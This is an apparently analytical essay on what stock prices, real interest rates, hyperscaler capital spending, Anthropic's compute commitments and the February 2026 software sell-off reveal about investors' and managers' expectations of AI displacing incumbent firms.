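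Investors' reaction to ChatGPT in November 2022 shows why exposure to AI isn't always a threat. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang scored companies by how many of their workers' tasks generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies rose by about 5 percent relative to the least exposed, according to Borri and colleagues. This rise was separate from AI's effect on the companies' products, and was larger at companies with valuable data. Investors apparently expected the owners of these companies to keep some of the savings from using AI.

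A call-centre company can't separate the two so easily, because it sells its workers' labour. Suppose it has revenue of $100 million, wages of $70 million and other costs of $20 million, leaving a profit of $10 million. AI then halves the wage bill. If the banks keep paying the same prices, profit rises to $45 million. If competition forces prices down by 40 percent, revenue falls to $60 million and profit to $5 million. The company advertises fewer jobs either way, but its shares should rise sharply if prices hold and fall sharply if they don't. Investors can also change their minds about which is more likely, as they did in the software sell-off of February 2026.

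### Should expected AI have raised interest rates?

Share prices show how investors rank companies, but they are a much worse guide to when investors expect AI to transform the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, point out that shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone, and that a government might seize the profits if people survived. The company that builds the technology may also be unlisted. Faster growth also raises the interest rate investors use to discount future profits, so it could lower share prices even if profits rise.

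They prefer real interest rates because both extreme outcomes push them the same way. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, define transformative AI as technology that either causes growth of more than 30 percent a year or makes humanity extinct. In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γg + m

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth, m is the annual risk of extinction, and γ is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, while growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. An extinction risk of 2 percent a year adds 2 percentage points.

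Investors who are unsure whether transformative AI is coming would push rates up by much less. If they think its arrival will make savings worthless, through either abundance or extinction, the annual chance of its arrival adds directly to the interest rate, just as the displacement hazard does when a company values a building. The 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent in March 2026. If it would have been 1.5 percent without AI, investors were allowing for a 1.25 percent chance of its arrival each year, or 31 percent over 30 years. If it would have been 2.5 percent, the chance over 30 years is 7 percent. Nobody knows the rate without AI precisely enough to choose between these figures.

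AI can also raise interest rates even if no one expects a transformation. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said that technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres, including through a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion, and that this was probably already pushing rates up.

Chow and colleagues supported their theory with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. But the economists acknowledge that their observations overlap, and no country in modern times has grown at close to 30 percent a year for decades. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

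Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth isn't all of one kind. Some of it comes from new products, not just more of the old ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra 50 years of healthy life in 2050 has a strong reason to save, however rich they expect to be by then.

Fear of missing out could have the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which a household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth when the technology is invented. In the model, households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition.

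### Can believers profit from the trade?

Even if the theory is right, low interest rates are good evidence only if somebody has a reason to correct them when they are wrong. An investor who thinks a price is wrong can normally profit by betting against it, but one who bets that AI will make money worthless can't enjoy the winnings when it does. They could spend their savings instead, but it would probably take tens of millions of people doing so to move global interest rates. A reader of Chow and colleagues made the related point that professional traders earn money by picking investments, not by telling clients to stop saving.

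The main reply is that the bet can pay off early. If the yield on a 30-year bond that pays nothing until maturity rises by 1 percentage point, its price falls by about 26 percent. If other investors became convinced that transformative AI was coming ten years before it arrived, someone who had bet against the bond would make a large profit and have years to spend it.

That makes the trade a bet on what other investors will come to believe, and when. A well-informed investor who is confident about AI but has no idea whether pension funds will agree in time might reasonably buy shares in chip makers instead, which can pay off in many futures where money still matters. Long-term interest rates therefore reflect the views of ordinary savers and pension funds more than the forecast of whoever knows most about AI.

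### What happened when new models came out

Measuring how yields change around AI news avoids the need to know what interest rates would have been without AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. To test whether the fall could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

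Over a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, even after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13 percent. The windows overlap a lot because more than half of the dates were in 2025. Dropping certain sets of two or three dates also makes the main result statistically insignificant. So the fall in yields is probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

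The economists also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier, but didn't change significantly around the 13 where they moved it later. This makes it more likely that AI caused the fall, because an unrelated cause would have had to coincide with the releases where forecasters moved the date earlier.

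Why yields fell is less clear. The table compares the main explanations.

| Possible reason for the fall | What investors would now expect from AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in consumption | Smaller gains in living standards | Would require a cut of 1.47 points in annual growth over the 30 releases |
| Less chance of extinction or extreme abundance | A less dramatic future | Would require a cut of 2.93 points in the annual chance |
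| The people who buy safe bonds miss out on the gains | Faster but unequal growth | The data can't test this |
| The rich gain most and save more | Large gains for wealthy households | The data can't test this |
| Faster growth makes government debt safer | Higher tax revenue | The cost of insuring against a US default barely moved |

The first two explanations need implausibly large changes. American growth is usually 2 or 3 percent a year, so investors would have had to stop expecting about half of it or more. To lower their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points, they would have had to start with an estimate at least that high. That would have added almost 3 points to real interest rates in 2022. This is hard to reconcile with Chow and colleagues' observation soon afterwards that long-term rates were low. Unequal gains seem more plausible, but mostly because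 the data can't rule them out.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the fall in yields. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper asked whether markets believe in transformative AI, and in September 2025 Marginal Revolution summarised it with the word "No". The July 2026 version concluded that investors take the possibility seriously. Both versions found that yields had fallen, so an outsider who uses yields to estimate when AI will arrive first has to choose an economic model, and that choice can reverse the answer.

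The releases had little effect on the S&P 500 index or on shares in the chip maker Nvidia. However, Borri and colleagues found that shares in companies with high broad AI betas beat shares in those with low ones by 1.7 percent in the five days around releases by leading AI companies. This comparison is more useful than the index for predicting displacement, because one company may gain the customers that another loses.

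### When managers and investors disagree

Neither a beta nor a bond yield shows what the managers of a threatened company believe. Suppose investors come to expect a displacement hazard of 7 percent a year, which halves the call-centre company's value, and the managers then approve the building that would earn $25 million a year. The managers may still agree with investors completely, because the building breaks even at a hazard of 14 percent.

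If the managers approve a building that would earn only $15 million a year, they disagree with the investors, because the building pays only if the hazard is below 0.7 percent. The managers may know that their largest customers have just signed long contracts. Or the investors may have noticed other call-centre companies losing business to AI, while the managers may be reluctant to believe it could happen to them. An outsider can't tell from the size of the disagreement who is right, but can use it to decide which facts to look for, starting with the length of the latest contracts.

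Managers and investors also influence each other. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money, so managers may cancel a building even if their forecast hasn't changed. Managers may also say what investors want to hear. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* found that a company with a one-standard-deviation higher agent beta was 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5 percent. The paper treats this as confirmation that the betas measure real exposure. This is probably partly right, but managers who had seen investors reward AI companies would also have had a reason to mention agents more often.

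The order of events can help separate the two. If the call-centre company stops signing long leases after its shares have fallen, its managers may only be responding to investors. If it stops while the shares are still high, they are more likely to be acting on something they have seen in their own business.

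## What does the data-centre spending of the largest technology companies reveal?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta report their capital expenditure every quarter and estimate their spending for the full year, so outsiders can see how managers revise their forecasts. Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the figures in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October | Spent in the third quarter |
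|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

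Third-quarter spending was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Most of it paid for data centres and their chips, although about a third of Amazon's went to businesses other than its cloud.

The total hardly changed between July and October. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Outsiders could have mistaken the cut, like the halted projects in Ohio, for a loss of confidence.

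None of the four has given a figure for 2027, but Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". On average, analysts expect the large cloud companies to spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and more than $1 trillion a year until 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Goldman Sachs notes that analysts' forecasts were too low in both 2024 and 2025, when they began the year expecting growth of about 20 percent and actual growth exceeded 50 percent.

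Signed commitments are stronger evidence than annual guidance because they are harder to reverse. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $332 billion at the end of March 2026 to $924 billion at the end of September. It had also committed $152 billion to leases that hadn't started and other obligations. Some of these commitments run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The purchases include energy and equipment that Alphabet will resell, so not all of them are investments in its own data centres. Still, purchase commitments grew in those six months by almost three times what the company will spend in 2026.

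### Alphabet's search business

Alphabet is both a threatened incumbent and one of the biggest spenders. Google Search and related services brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, half of the company's revenue, and AI chatbots can answer many of the same questions. Google's response includes AI Mode, a version of search that writes an answer instead of mainly listing links.

In October 2026 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that search revenue had grown more slowly partly because AI Mode earned less per query than ordinary search. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reports that he also blamed currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. Search revenue grew 19 percent in the first quarter, 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, for which analysts had expected 15 percent.

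Clicks on Google's adverts rose 8 percent in the third quarter and the price of each click rose 4 percent, which together give the 12 percent. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks had grown 11 percent. Yet the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said searches were growing faster than at any time in five years. Users were therefore searching more without clicking on adverts at the same rate, as one would expect if AI answers satisfied them.

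Schindler also said that most AI Mode queries were additional, meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google. Suppose an ordinary search earns 10 cents, an AI Mode query earns 6, and out of 100 AI Mode queries, 60 are additional and 40 replace ordinary searches. Google earns $6 from the 100 queries and loses $4 from the searches they replace, so it gains as long as an AI Mode query earns more than 4 cents. If half of the 40 replaced searches would have gone to a chatbot anyway, the break-even point falls to 2 cents. Google hasn't said how much less an AI Mode query earns than an ordinary search.

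This is the replacement effect weakening under threat. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, said in Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026) that Google was cannibalising its own product because somebody else would if it didn't.

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent the day after the results, their worst day since the company went public 22 years earlier. The fall cut the company's value by about $500 billion. If investors valued the whole company as π / (r + h), with r + h at 7 percent, the fall implies that they raised their estimate of the annual displacement hazard by about 1 percentage point. The true increase was probably smaller, because investors were also reacting to the spending and to earnings that missed forecasts. Part of that miss came from an $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's shareholdings, while operating income rose 30 percent.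 Google Search's revenue is still growing, so AI has not displaced it under the definition used here.

### Defending search or serving cloud customers?

Alphabet also rents out computing, and that business is growing much faster. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's revenue as $30.71 billion, up 103 percent in a year, and its operating income as $11.12 billion, up from $3.59 billion.

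Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of its capital spending is for search and how much is for cloud customers. It may not split its spending this way internally either, since the same data centre can run AI Mode searches in the morning and a customer's software in the afternoon. Cloud revenue is also hard to divide, because, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out, the big cloud companies don't report AI and ordinary computing separately.

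An outsider can still ask whether cloud demand alone could justify the spending. Google Cloud's quarterly operating income rose by $7.5 billion in a year, or $30 billion at an annual rate, and that figure already allows for wear on the equipment. A 10 percent return on the $200 billion that Alphabet expects to spend in 2026 would be $20 billion. One more year of growth like the last would therefore pay for the whole of 2026's investment, even if none of it helped search. (The comparison is generous, because the equipment behind the recent growth cost less than $200 billion.)

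Other companies' budgets support the same conclusion. Amazon plans to spend more than Alphabet even though it has no comparable search engine to defend. But Meta, which gets most of its revenue from advertising, plans to spend about 70 percent as much as Alphabet, so a company can also spend on this scale without a cloud business like Google's.

Cloud demand probably accounts for more of the increase in Alphabet's data-centre spending than the defence of search does. Alphabet's managers might have approved nearly the same budget even if they considered search perfectly safe, so the total is a poor guide to what they expect to happen to search. The speed at which Google moves people to AI Mode is better evidence, because each ordinary search that AI Mode replaces costs Google money now.

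Cloud computing also protects Alphabet if people leave Google for a rival's chatbot. The rival would need more computing and might rent some of it from Google, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, already does. Alphabet would then lose advertising revenue and gain cloud revenue, though there is no reason to expect the two amounts to match. Readers can't tell from Alphabet's accounts how much of its data-centre spending is for this protection and how much is to meet demand.

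### Why a modest probability can justify heavy spending

In July 2024 Pichai told analysts that for Alphabet the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to a transcript quoted in Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argued in October 2026 that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. He agreed that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient, but said the opportunity couldn't be postponed.

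Suppose a company is considering another $50 billion of data centres. If demand for AI turns out to be weak, it loses W = $20 billion, because it can use some of the capacity for other things and order less next year. If demand is strong and the company hasn't built, rivals take its customers and it loses U = $180 billion. With a probability p of strong demand, it should build if pU is greater than (1 − p)W, which means

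p > W / (W + U)

Here, building is worthwhile if the chance of strong demand is above 10 percent. Managers who put that chance at 15 percent should therefore build, even though they see an 85 percent chance that they will regret it.

The resulting bound on timing is very loose. If "strong demand" means that AI services take most of the search market within five years, a 10 percent chance of it implies a hazard of about 2 percent a year. At that constant rate, the median time until it happens is 33 years. An outsider who infers from the $50 billion that managers expect search to collapse soon could be wrong by decades.

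The argument depends on U, which outsiders can't observe and executives have good reason to exaggerate when investors complain about spending. The argument also doesn't show whether the investment will earn much. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and AI partners. But it warns that such spending still destroys value if the new capacity earns a low return.

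### What Wachter and Wachter infer from the total

The estimate by Wachter and Wachter that AI productivity must rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending comes from a model with an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Each produces output Y from capital K according to

Y = z^(1−α) K^α

where z is productivity and α, the share of output that goes to capital, is one-third. Companies add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. It follows that the amount of capital a sector wants is proportional to its productivity. If AI becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as many data centres.

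The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Before the boom, in 2022, the four companies above and Oracle invested $155 billion. If a quarter of their capital wore out each year and they were only replacing it, they had $620 billion of capital.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they invest $2,452 billion, counting forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027.
3. If productivity rises by a factor x, the companies replace a quarter of the old capital and build up to 620x in the first year, then replace a quarter of the new total in each of the next three.

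Total investment is therefore 620(0.25 + x − 1 + 0.75x). Setting this equal to 2,452 gives x = 2.69. If the required return hasn't changed, it affects the old and new capital equally and cancels out, so an outsider doesn't need to know it.

The same calculation for each company gives 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's figure is high mainly because it invested so little in 2022. Some of its large AI customers also pay in advance for the chips or supply their own, so its buildings partly reflect its customers' forecasts.

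Changing the inputs changes x, but not enough to overturn the result. The estimate for investment in 2027 is $1,090 billion. If investment instead stayed at its 2026 level, x would be 2.4. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, x would be 2.3. The rise in guidance since the paper came out in June makes almost no difference.

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

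| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra growth in GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy | Later investment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter assumed these probabilities rather than deriving them from the companies' spending. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about each year, and chose the dates partly because industry forecasts cover them. We can infer from the investment data how large a gain managers seem to be counting on if they are right, but almost nothing about when a later jump would come.

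The average analyst forecast that Vanguard reports for 2030 is $1.2 trillion, very close to the investment in the middle row and almost three times that in the top row. The analysts may just be extending a trend, and their forecasts don't cover exactly the same companies. But if the forecast is right and the companies are spending sensibly, the first jump in productivity won't be enough to justify that much investment.

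At best, the calculation measures what managers believe, and it does that only if the five companies aren't wasting money overall. Wachter and Wachter give two reasons they might be. Managers may all be too optimistic, as those at companies laying fibre-optic cable were in the late 1990s. Or each company may be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. The estimate could also be too low, because cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, would invest less than the technology justifies.

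Even a correct estimate would reveal little about a particular incumbent. In the model, the AI sector's annual output grows from about $870 billion to $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027. If customers paid for a fifth of that increase by spending less with other suppliers, those suppliers would lose nearly $300 billion a year. The model can't show whether they would be call centres, publishers or software companies.

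### Why Anthropic buys less computing than it may need

AI developers have to commit to computing before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's amended filing for its share sale listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $71 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026 and $452 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

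These commitments are very large for a company of Anthropic's size. It had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion of it on computing, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The commitments to 2030 average $106 billion a year, nearly five times the annual rate of that spending.

Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company as cautious. In December 2025 he said that buying too little computing power could send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. The company therefore planned for a low level of growth, which it thought it had about a 90 percent chance of exceeding.

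Amodei and Pichai seem to disagree about whether buying too much or too little is worse, but they may have the same forecast. Suppose both companies see a 10 percent chance of needing less than 40 units of computing in 2028 and a 10 percent chance of needing more than 250. If a shortage would hurt Alphabet nine times as much as a surplus, as in the $50 billion example, it should add capacity until the chance of needing more falls to 10 percent, which means ordering 250 units. If a surplus would hurt Anthropic nine times as much as a shortage, it should order 40.

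If both companies overestimated demand, Alphabet could pay for its idle data centres out of its search profits, while Anthropic might go bankrupt. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while many of its bills are fixed. An outsider who ignored this difference in risk would think Alphabet expected six times as much demand as Anthropic did.

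Anthropic's commitments are therefore better evidence of strong expectations than Alphabet's. If Anthropic still follows the rule Amodei described, its managers are about 90 percent sure they will be able to pay an average of $106 billion a year until 2030. But he described the rule before Anthropic signed many of these contracts, and revenue isn't its only means of paying. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the first year's commitments without any revenue.

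Some of the commitments are also easier to escape than others. According to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026), an earlier draft of the filing listed at least $518 billion over about ten years, and roughly 80 percent of that either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the computing. In contrast, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total about $45 billion over the full term, but Anthropic was bound to pay for only about three months at a time, or less than $4 billion.

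OpenAI appears to accept more risk. Peterson cites a Financial Times report of a private presentation in which the company projected that, from 2026 to 2030, it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in. It can do that only if investors keep funding it, so its plans depend on their beliefs as well as its managers'.

The developers' commitments and the cloud companies' spending rest partly on the same forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, and that Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years. When Amazon builds a data centre to fill an order from Anthropic, an outsider who treats the order and the building as independent evidence counts Anthropic's forecast twice.

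### How long the chips last

A data-centre building may last for decades, but most of the spending is on shorter-lived equipment. In the third quarter, about 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure was for servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent was for data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years.

A company that buys a server in 2026 needs to forecast demand only until about 2032, or 2030 if Wachter and Wachter's four-year life is more realistic, so the purchase is not evidence of what its managers expect in 2035. The call-centre company's ten-year building requires a longer forecast, even though it costs a tiny fraction as much. Among the technology companies' commitments, the buildings, long leases and electricity contracts provide the best evidence about the 2030s. Alphabet, for example, signed a $9.9 billion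 power agreement in January 2026 that covers 2027 to 2047.

The assumed life of servers also greatly affects profits. If Alphabet spends $130 billion on servers in 2026, it will record a cost of about $22 billion a year over six years, or $43 billion a year over three. For that one year's purchases, the difference equals 13 percent of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating income. If six years proves too long, Google Cloud's recent profits were overstated, and the estimate above that cloud demand could justify the spending was too optimistic.

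AI models lose their value much faster than this. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks model versions sold through OpenRouter, the marketplace that supplied the usage data for exposure betas. A leading version's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks and fell by 96 percent in its first year, mostly because rivals released newer models. The market grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the typical version still on sale after a year earned roughly as much as before.

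That 96 percent doesn't apply to chips, because a chip that ran last year's model can usually run this year's. Chips become obsolete when better chips arrive. Amazon says the Trainium4 chip it plans to produce in 2027 will do six times as much computing as its predecessor, on one measure. While computing is scarce, customers will rent the old chips too. If supply catches up, customers will probably drop the old ones first, so how long a chip stays in use depends partly on whether the demand forecast that led the company to buy it was right.

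Models lose value quickly, which affects the developers' forecasts more directly. Anthropic can't pay for computing in 2030 with revenue from the models it sells today, so its commitments make sense only if its managers expect to keep releasing competitive models for years. That is a forecast about Anthropic's position as well as about AI.

### Is the spending a bubble?

People who think it is can point to the fall in the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending. It came to $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The largest AI developers also have to grow very fast to justify what investors have paid for them. Peterson calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years to support their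 valuations from the spring of 2026, if investors require a 15 percent return and the companies eventually keep 25 percent of revenue as cash. If investors require 10 percent and the companies keep 40 percent, the figure is $733 billion. Their combined revenue was running at about $71 billion a year when those valuations were set.

Customers are using the data-centre capacity and paying for it, which makes a comparison with unused fibre-optic cable unconvincing for now. Google Cloud's operating income tripled in a year, revenue at Microsoft's Azure cloud grew 48 percent, and Microsoft still couldn't meet demand. Current demand is weaker evidence about 2030, because some customers are AI developers who pay with investors' money and would buy less if that money stopped.

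Another reply, that AI spending is small compared with earlier technology booms, is out of date. Goldman Sachs noted that AI spending had recently been about 0.8 percent of GDP, while earlier booms peaked at 1.5 percent or more. It calculated that spending would have to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match one of those peaks, and the four companies' guidance is now above that. Wachter and Wachter put the 2026 forecast for their five companies at 2.4 percent of American GDP, although some of the spending is abroad.

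They prefer a comparison with American railways. Companies kept adding track until 1916 and later abandoned 63 percent of it, mostly because of competition from cars and lorries. Income per person had nearly tripled in the meantime, so the waste didn't mean the technology had failed. But track laid too early could still be used when traffic arrived decades later. If AI equipment lost a quarter of its value each year and demand arrived five years late, only 24 percent of that value would be left. Like the telephone companies that bought 3G licences, the buyers could be right about the technology and still lose most of their money.

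A crash would not necessarily give threatened incumbents more time. Owners of idle data centres would probably cut their prices to earn some income before their chips became obsolete, which would help customers such as a start-up that answers banks' telephone calls. But if investors also stopped funding the start-up, it might not survive to use the cheaper computing. A call-centre company that saw technology companies cancelling data centres would therefore need to know whether its rivals still had money before deciding that the threat had receded.

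## What are the firms with the most to lose doing?

Most of the companies whose products AI might replace own no large data centres. A firm that sells legal databases or sales software can rent its computing, so outsiders can learn very little from its capital spending. Its prices, staffing, acquisitions and cash returns to shareholders are more useful evidence. In early 2026 investors suddenly decided that many of these firms were in trouble, and by the autumn there were results to check that view against.

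### The February 2026 sell-off

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that can read, edit and create files in a folder on the user's computer. It then added 11 plugins that adapt the agent to particular jobs. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* lists sales, finance, law, marketing and customer support among them. Cowork was a research preview for paying users, so almost no company could have used it to replace existing software yet.

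Investors sold anyway. Many of the companies whose shares they sold provide software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet and pay for by subscription, often at a fixed price per user, or "seat". The bank Jefferies called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse".

Estimates of the losses range from $285 billion to $2 trillion, mostly because they measure different things. *Claude Cowork* (Dominguez, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's figure of $285 billion for software shares. *AI's $400 billion hit* (Axios, 2026) put the total above $400 billion by 9 February, with the sector down 25 percent. By the end of that week, the software and services companies in the S&P 500 had lost roughly $830 billion since 28 January, according to climateerinvest (2026). *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) uses the $2 trillion figure, which covers a whole year.

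iTiger's *The Stock Market Is Reflecting Fears of an AI Apocalypse* reports that only 15 of the 114 shares in a large software fund had risen since New Year. Shares in Thomson Reuters (legal research), LegalZoom (legal documents) and Intuit (tax software) were among the first to fall. Selling then spread to commercial property, freight and the asset managers that lend to private companies, many of them software firms.

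A second wave came on Monday 23 February. IBM's shares fell 13 percent, their worst day since October 2000, after Anthropic said its tools could help modernise programs written in Cobol, an old language used on IBM's mainframes. The evening before, the firm Citrini Research had published a hypothetical scenario in which AI badly damages the economy. WSJ's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work* (2026) reports both events and a reply from Anthropic's Scott White, who thought it was an overreach to connect the market's moves to his company's products.

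White had a point about the market as a whole. President Trump had announced higher tariffs that weekend, as Fintool notes, and investors were also worried about the largest technology companies' spending. But tariffs don't explain why IBM fell so much further than other companies on the day Anthropic wrote about Cobol.

As recently as October, investors had been pricing nearly every technology company as a winner, according to Reid, a strategist quoted in Fortune (2026). Some of the February losses may therefore reflect investors abandoning that implausible belief more than adopting a new date for displacement.

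### How soon did investors expect displacement?

Under the valuation formula used earlier, π / (r + h), a 25 percent fall in value implies a fairly modest rise in the displacement hazard. If r + h starts at 7 percent, it rises to 9.3 percent, which means investors have added 2.3 percentage points to the annual hazard. If they had previously seen no risk, they would now give the average software company about a 79 percent chance of surviving the next ten years, and the median time to displacement would be about 30 years.

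Most software companies were also expected to grow, which makes their value more sensitive to bad news. If profits grow at a rate g, the formula becomes π / (r + h − g). With g at 3 percent, a rise of only 1.3 percentage points in the hazard would produce the same fall. Slower growth alone could also produce it, without any displacement.

Some investors were far more pessimistic. Semafor's *AI poses existential threat to software, fund manager warns* (2026) reports that Nick Evans, a fund manager at Polar Capital, expected few kinds of software to survive apart from infrastructure and cybersecurity, and compared the rest to print media in the 2000s. If most investors had agreed with him, prices would have fallen by much more than 25 percent. The average price probably reflected a minority who expected a collapse like that of newspapers and a majority who expected slower growth.

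### Which firms fell most

*Generative AI product displacement risk* (Green, Li and Papanikolaou, 2026) found that firms whose products are easier to deliver digitally did worse than others around the launch of the Cowork plugins, according to the summary in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*.

After ChatGPT appeared, investors rewarded companies whose workers were exposed to AI. Green and colleagues instead consider whether a rival could supply a company's product. A company that sells contract templates as downloads has no factory, warehouse or delivery network to protect it, and its customers can get a substitute from an AI system. A lift manufacturer's office staff may be just as exposed to AI as the template company's, but its customers can't get a lift from an AI system.

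The finding helps explain why LegalZoom's shares fell along with Salesforce's, although the companies have little else in common. I'd hesitate to conclude much more from it. Digital companies tend to have high valuations that depend on profits many years away, so their shares usually fall further when investors get nervous about anything, including tariffs. Ease of delivery is also a poor measure of how easily customers can leave. Salesforce's product is entirely digital, but a company that has stored ten years of customer records in it can't switch quickly. Ranking firms by how far their shares fell also doesn't show when AI might displace them.

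### What the companies reported by the autumn

Share prices kept falling into the spring. 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), a Chinese industry report, tracked an index of 153 listed business software companies, weighted equally so that a few giants couldn't dominate it. The index was down 23.8 percent by 10 April. The mood improved as companies published their results and orders.

People who thought the panic was mistaken pointed mainly to Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customers. Annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, its AI agent product, went from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of launch, according to Henriques. In the quarter to July, AI agents' use of Salesforce's applications rose sixfold. "We're told agents accessing our system would kill apps—well, actually, usage is exploding," chief executive Marc Benioff said in *Salesforce CEO Benioff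 Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026). *AI Isn't Eating SaaS* (Sirois, 2026) described how shares in Salesforce and ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, jumped after the companies reported results. In September the Hindustan Times ran a headline saying that the disruption was real but slower than many had feared (*AI Is Disrupting Software Companies*, 2026).

Henriques and his co-authors argue, contrary to the bears, that AI models are becoming interchangeable while the customer data that agents need stays valuable, and Salesforce holds a great deal of it. An agent trying to close a sale still has to look up the customer, record the conversation and store the contract somewhere.

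I find this a convincing argument that Salesforce will survive, but a less convincing one about its revenue. Agentforce's $1.5 billion is under 4 percent of the company's annual sales, which exceed $40 billion, and some of it may come from customers who would otherwise have bought more seats. The sixfold rise in agents' use could mean that agents make Salesforce more valuable, or that they are replacing the salespeople whose seats pay for it. If a customer cuts its sales staff from 100 to 60 and the agents look up twice as many records as the departed 40 did, usage rises but seat revenue from that customer falls by 40 percent.

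Aneel Bhusri, who runs Workday, has offered a defence with the same weakness. In *Workday's Aneel Bhusri has seen every tech wave* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he calls AI "more of a labor disrupter" than a threat to software. But Workday generally prices its personnel and finance software by how many people a customer employs. If AI lets a customer manage with fewer employees, Workday loses revenue when the contract is renewed, even if the customer is happy with the software. The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn't Over For Workday* makes a similar distinction, judging that AI seems unlikely to replace Workday completely but may limit its growth. Some customers were already using other companies' agents.

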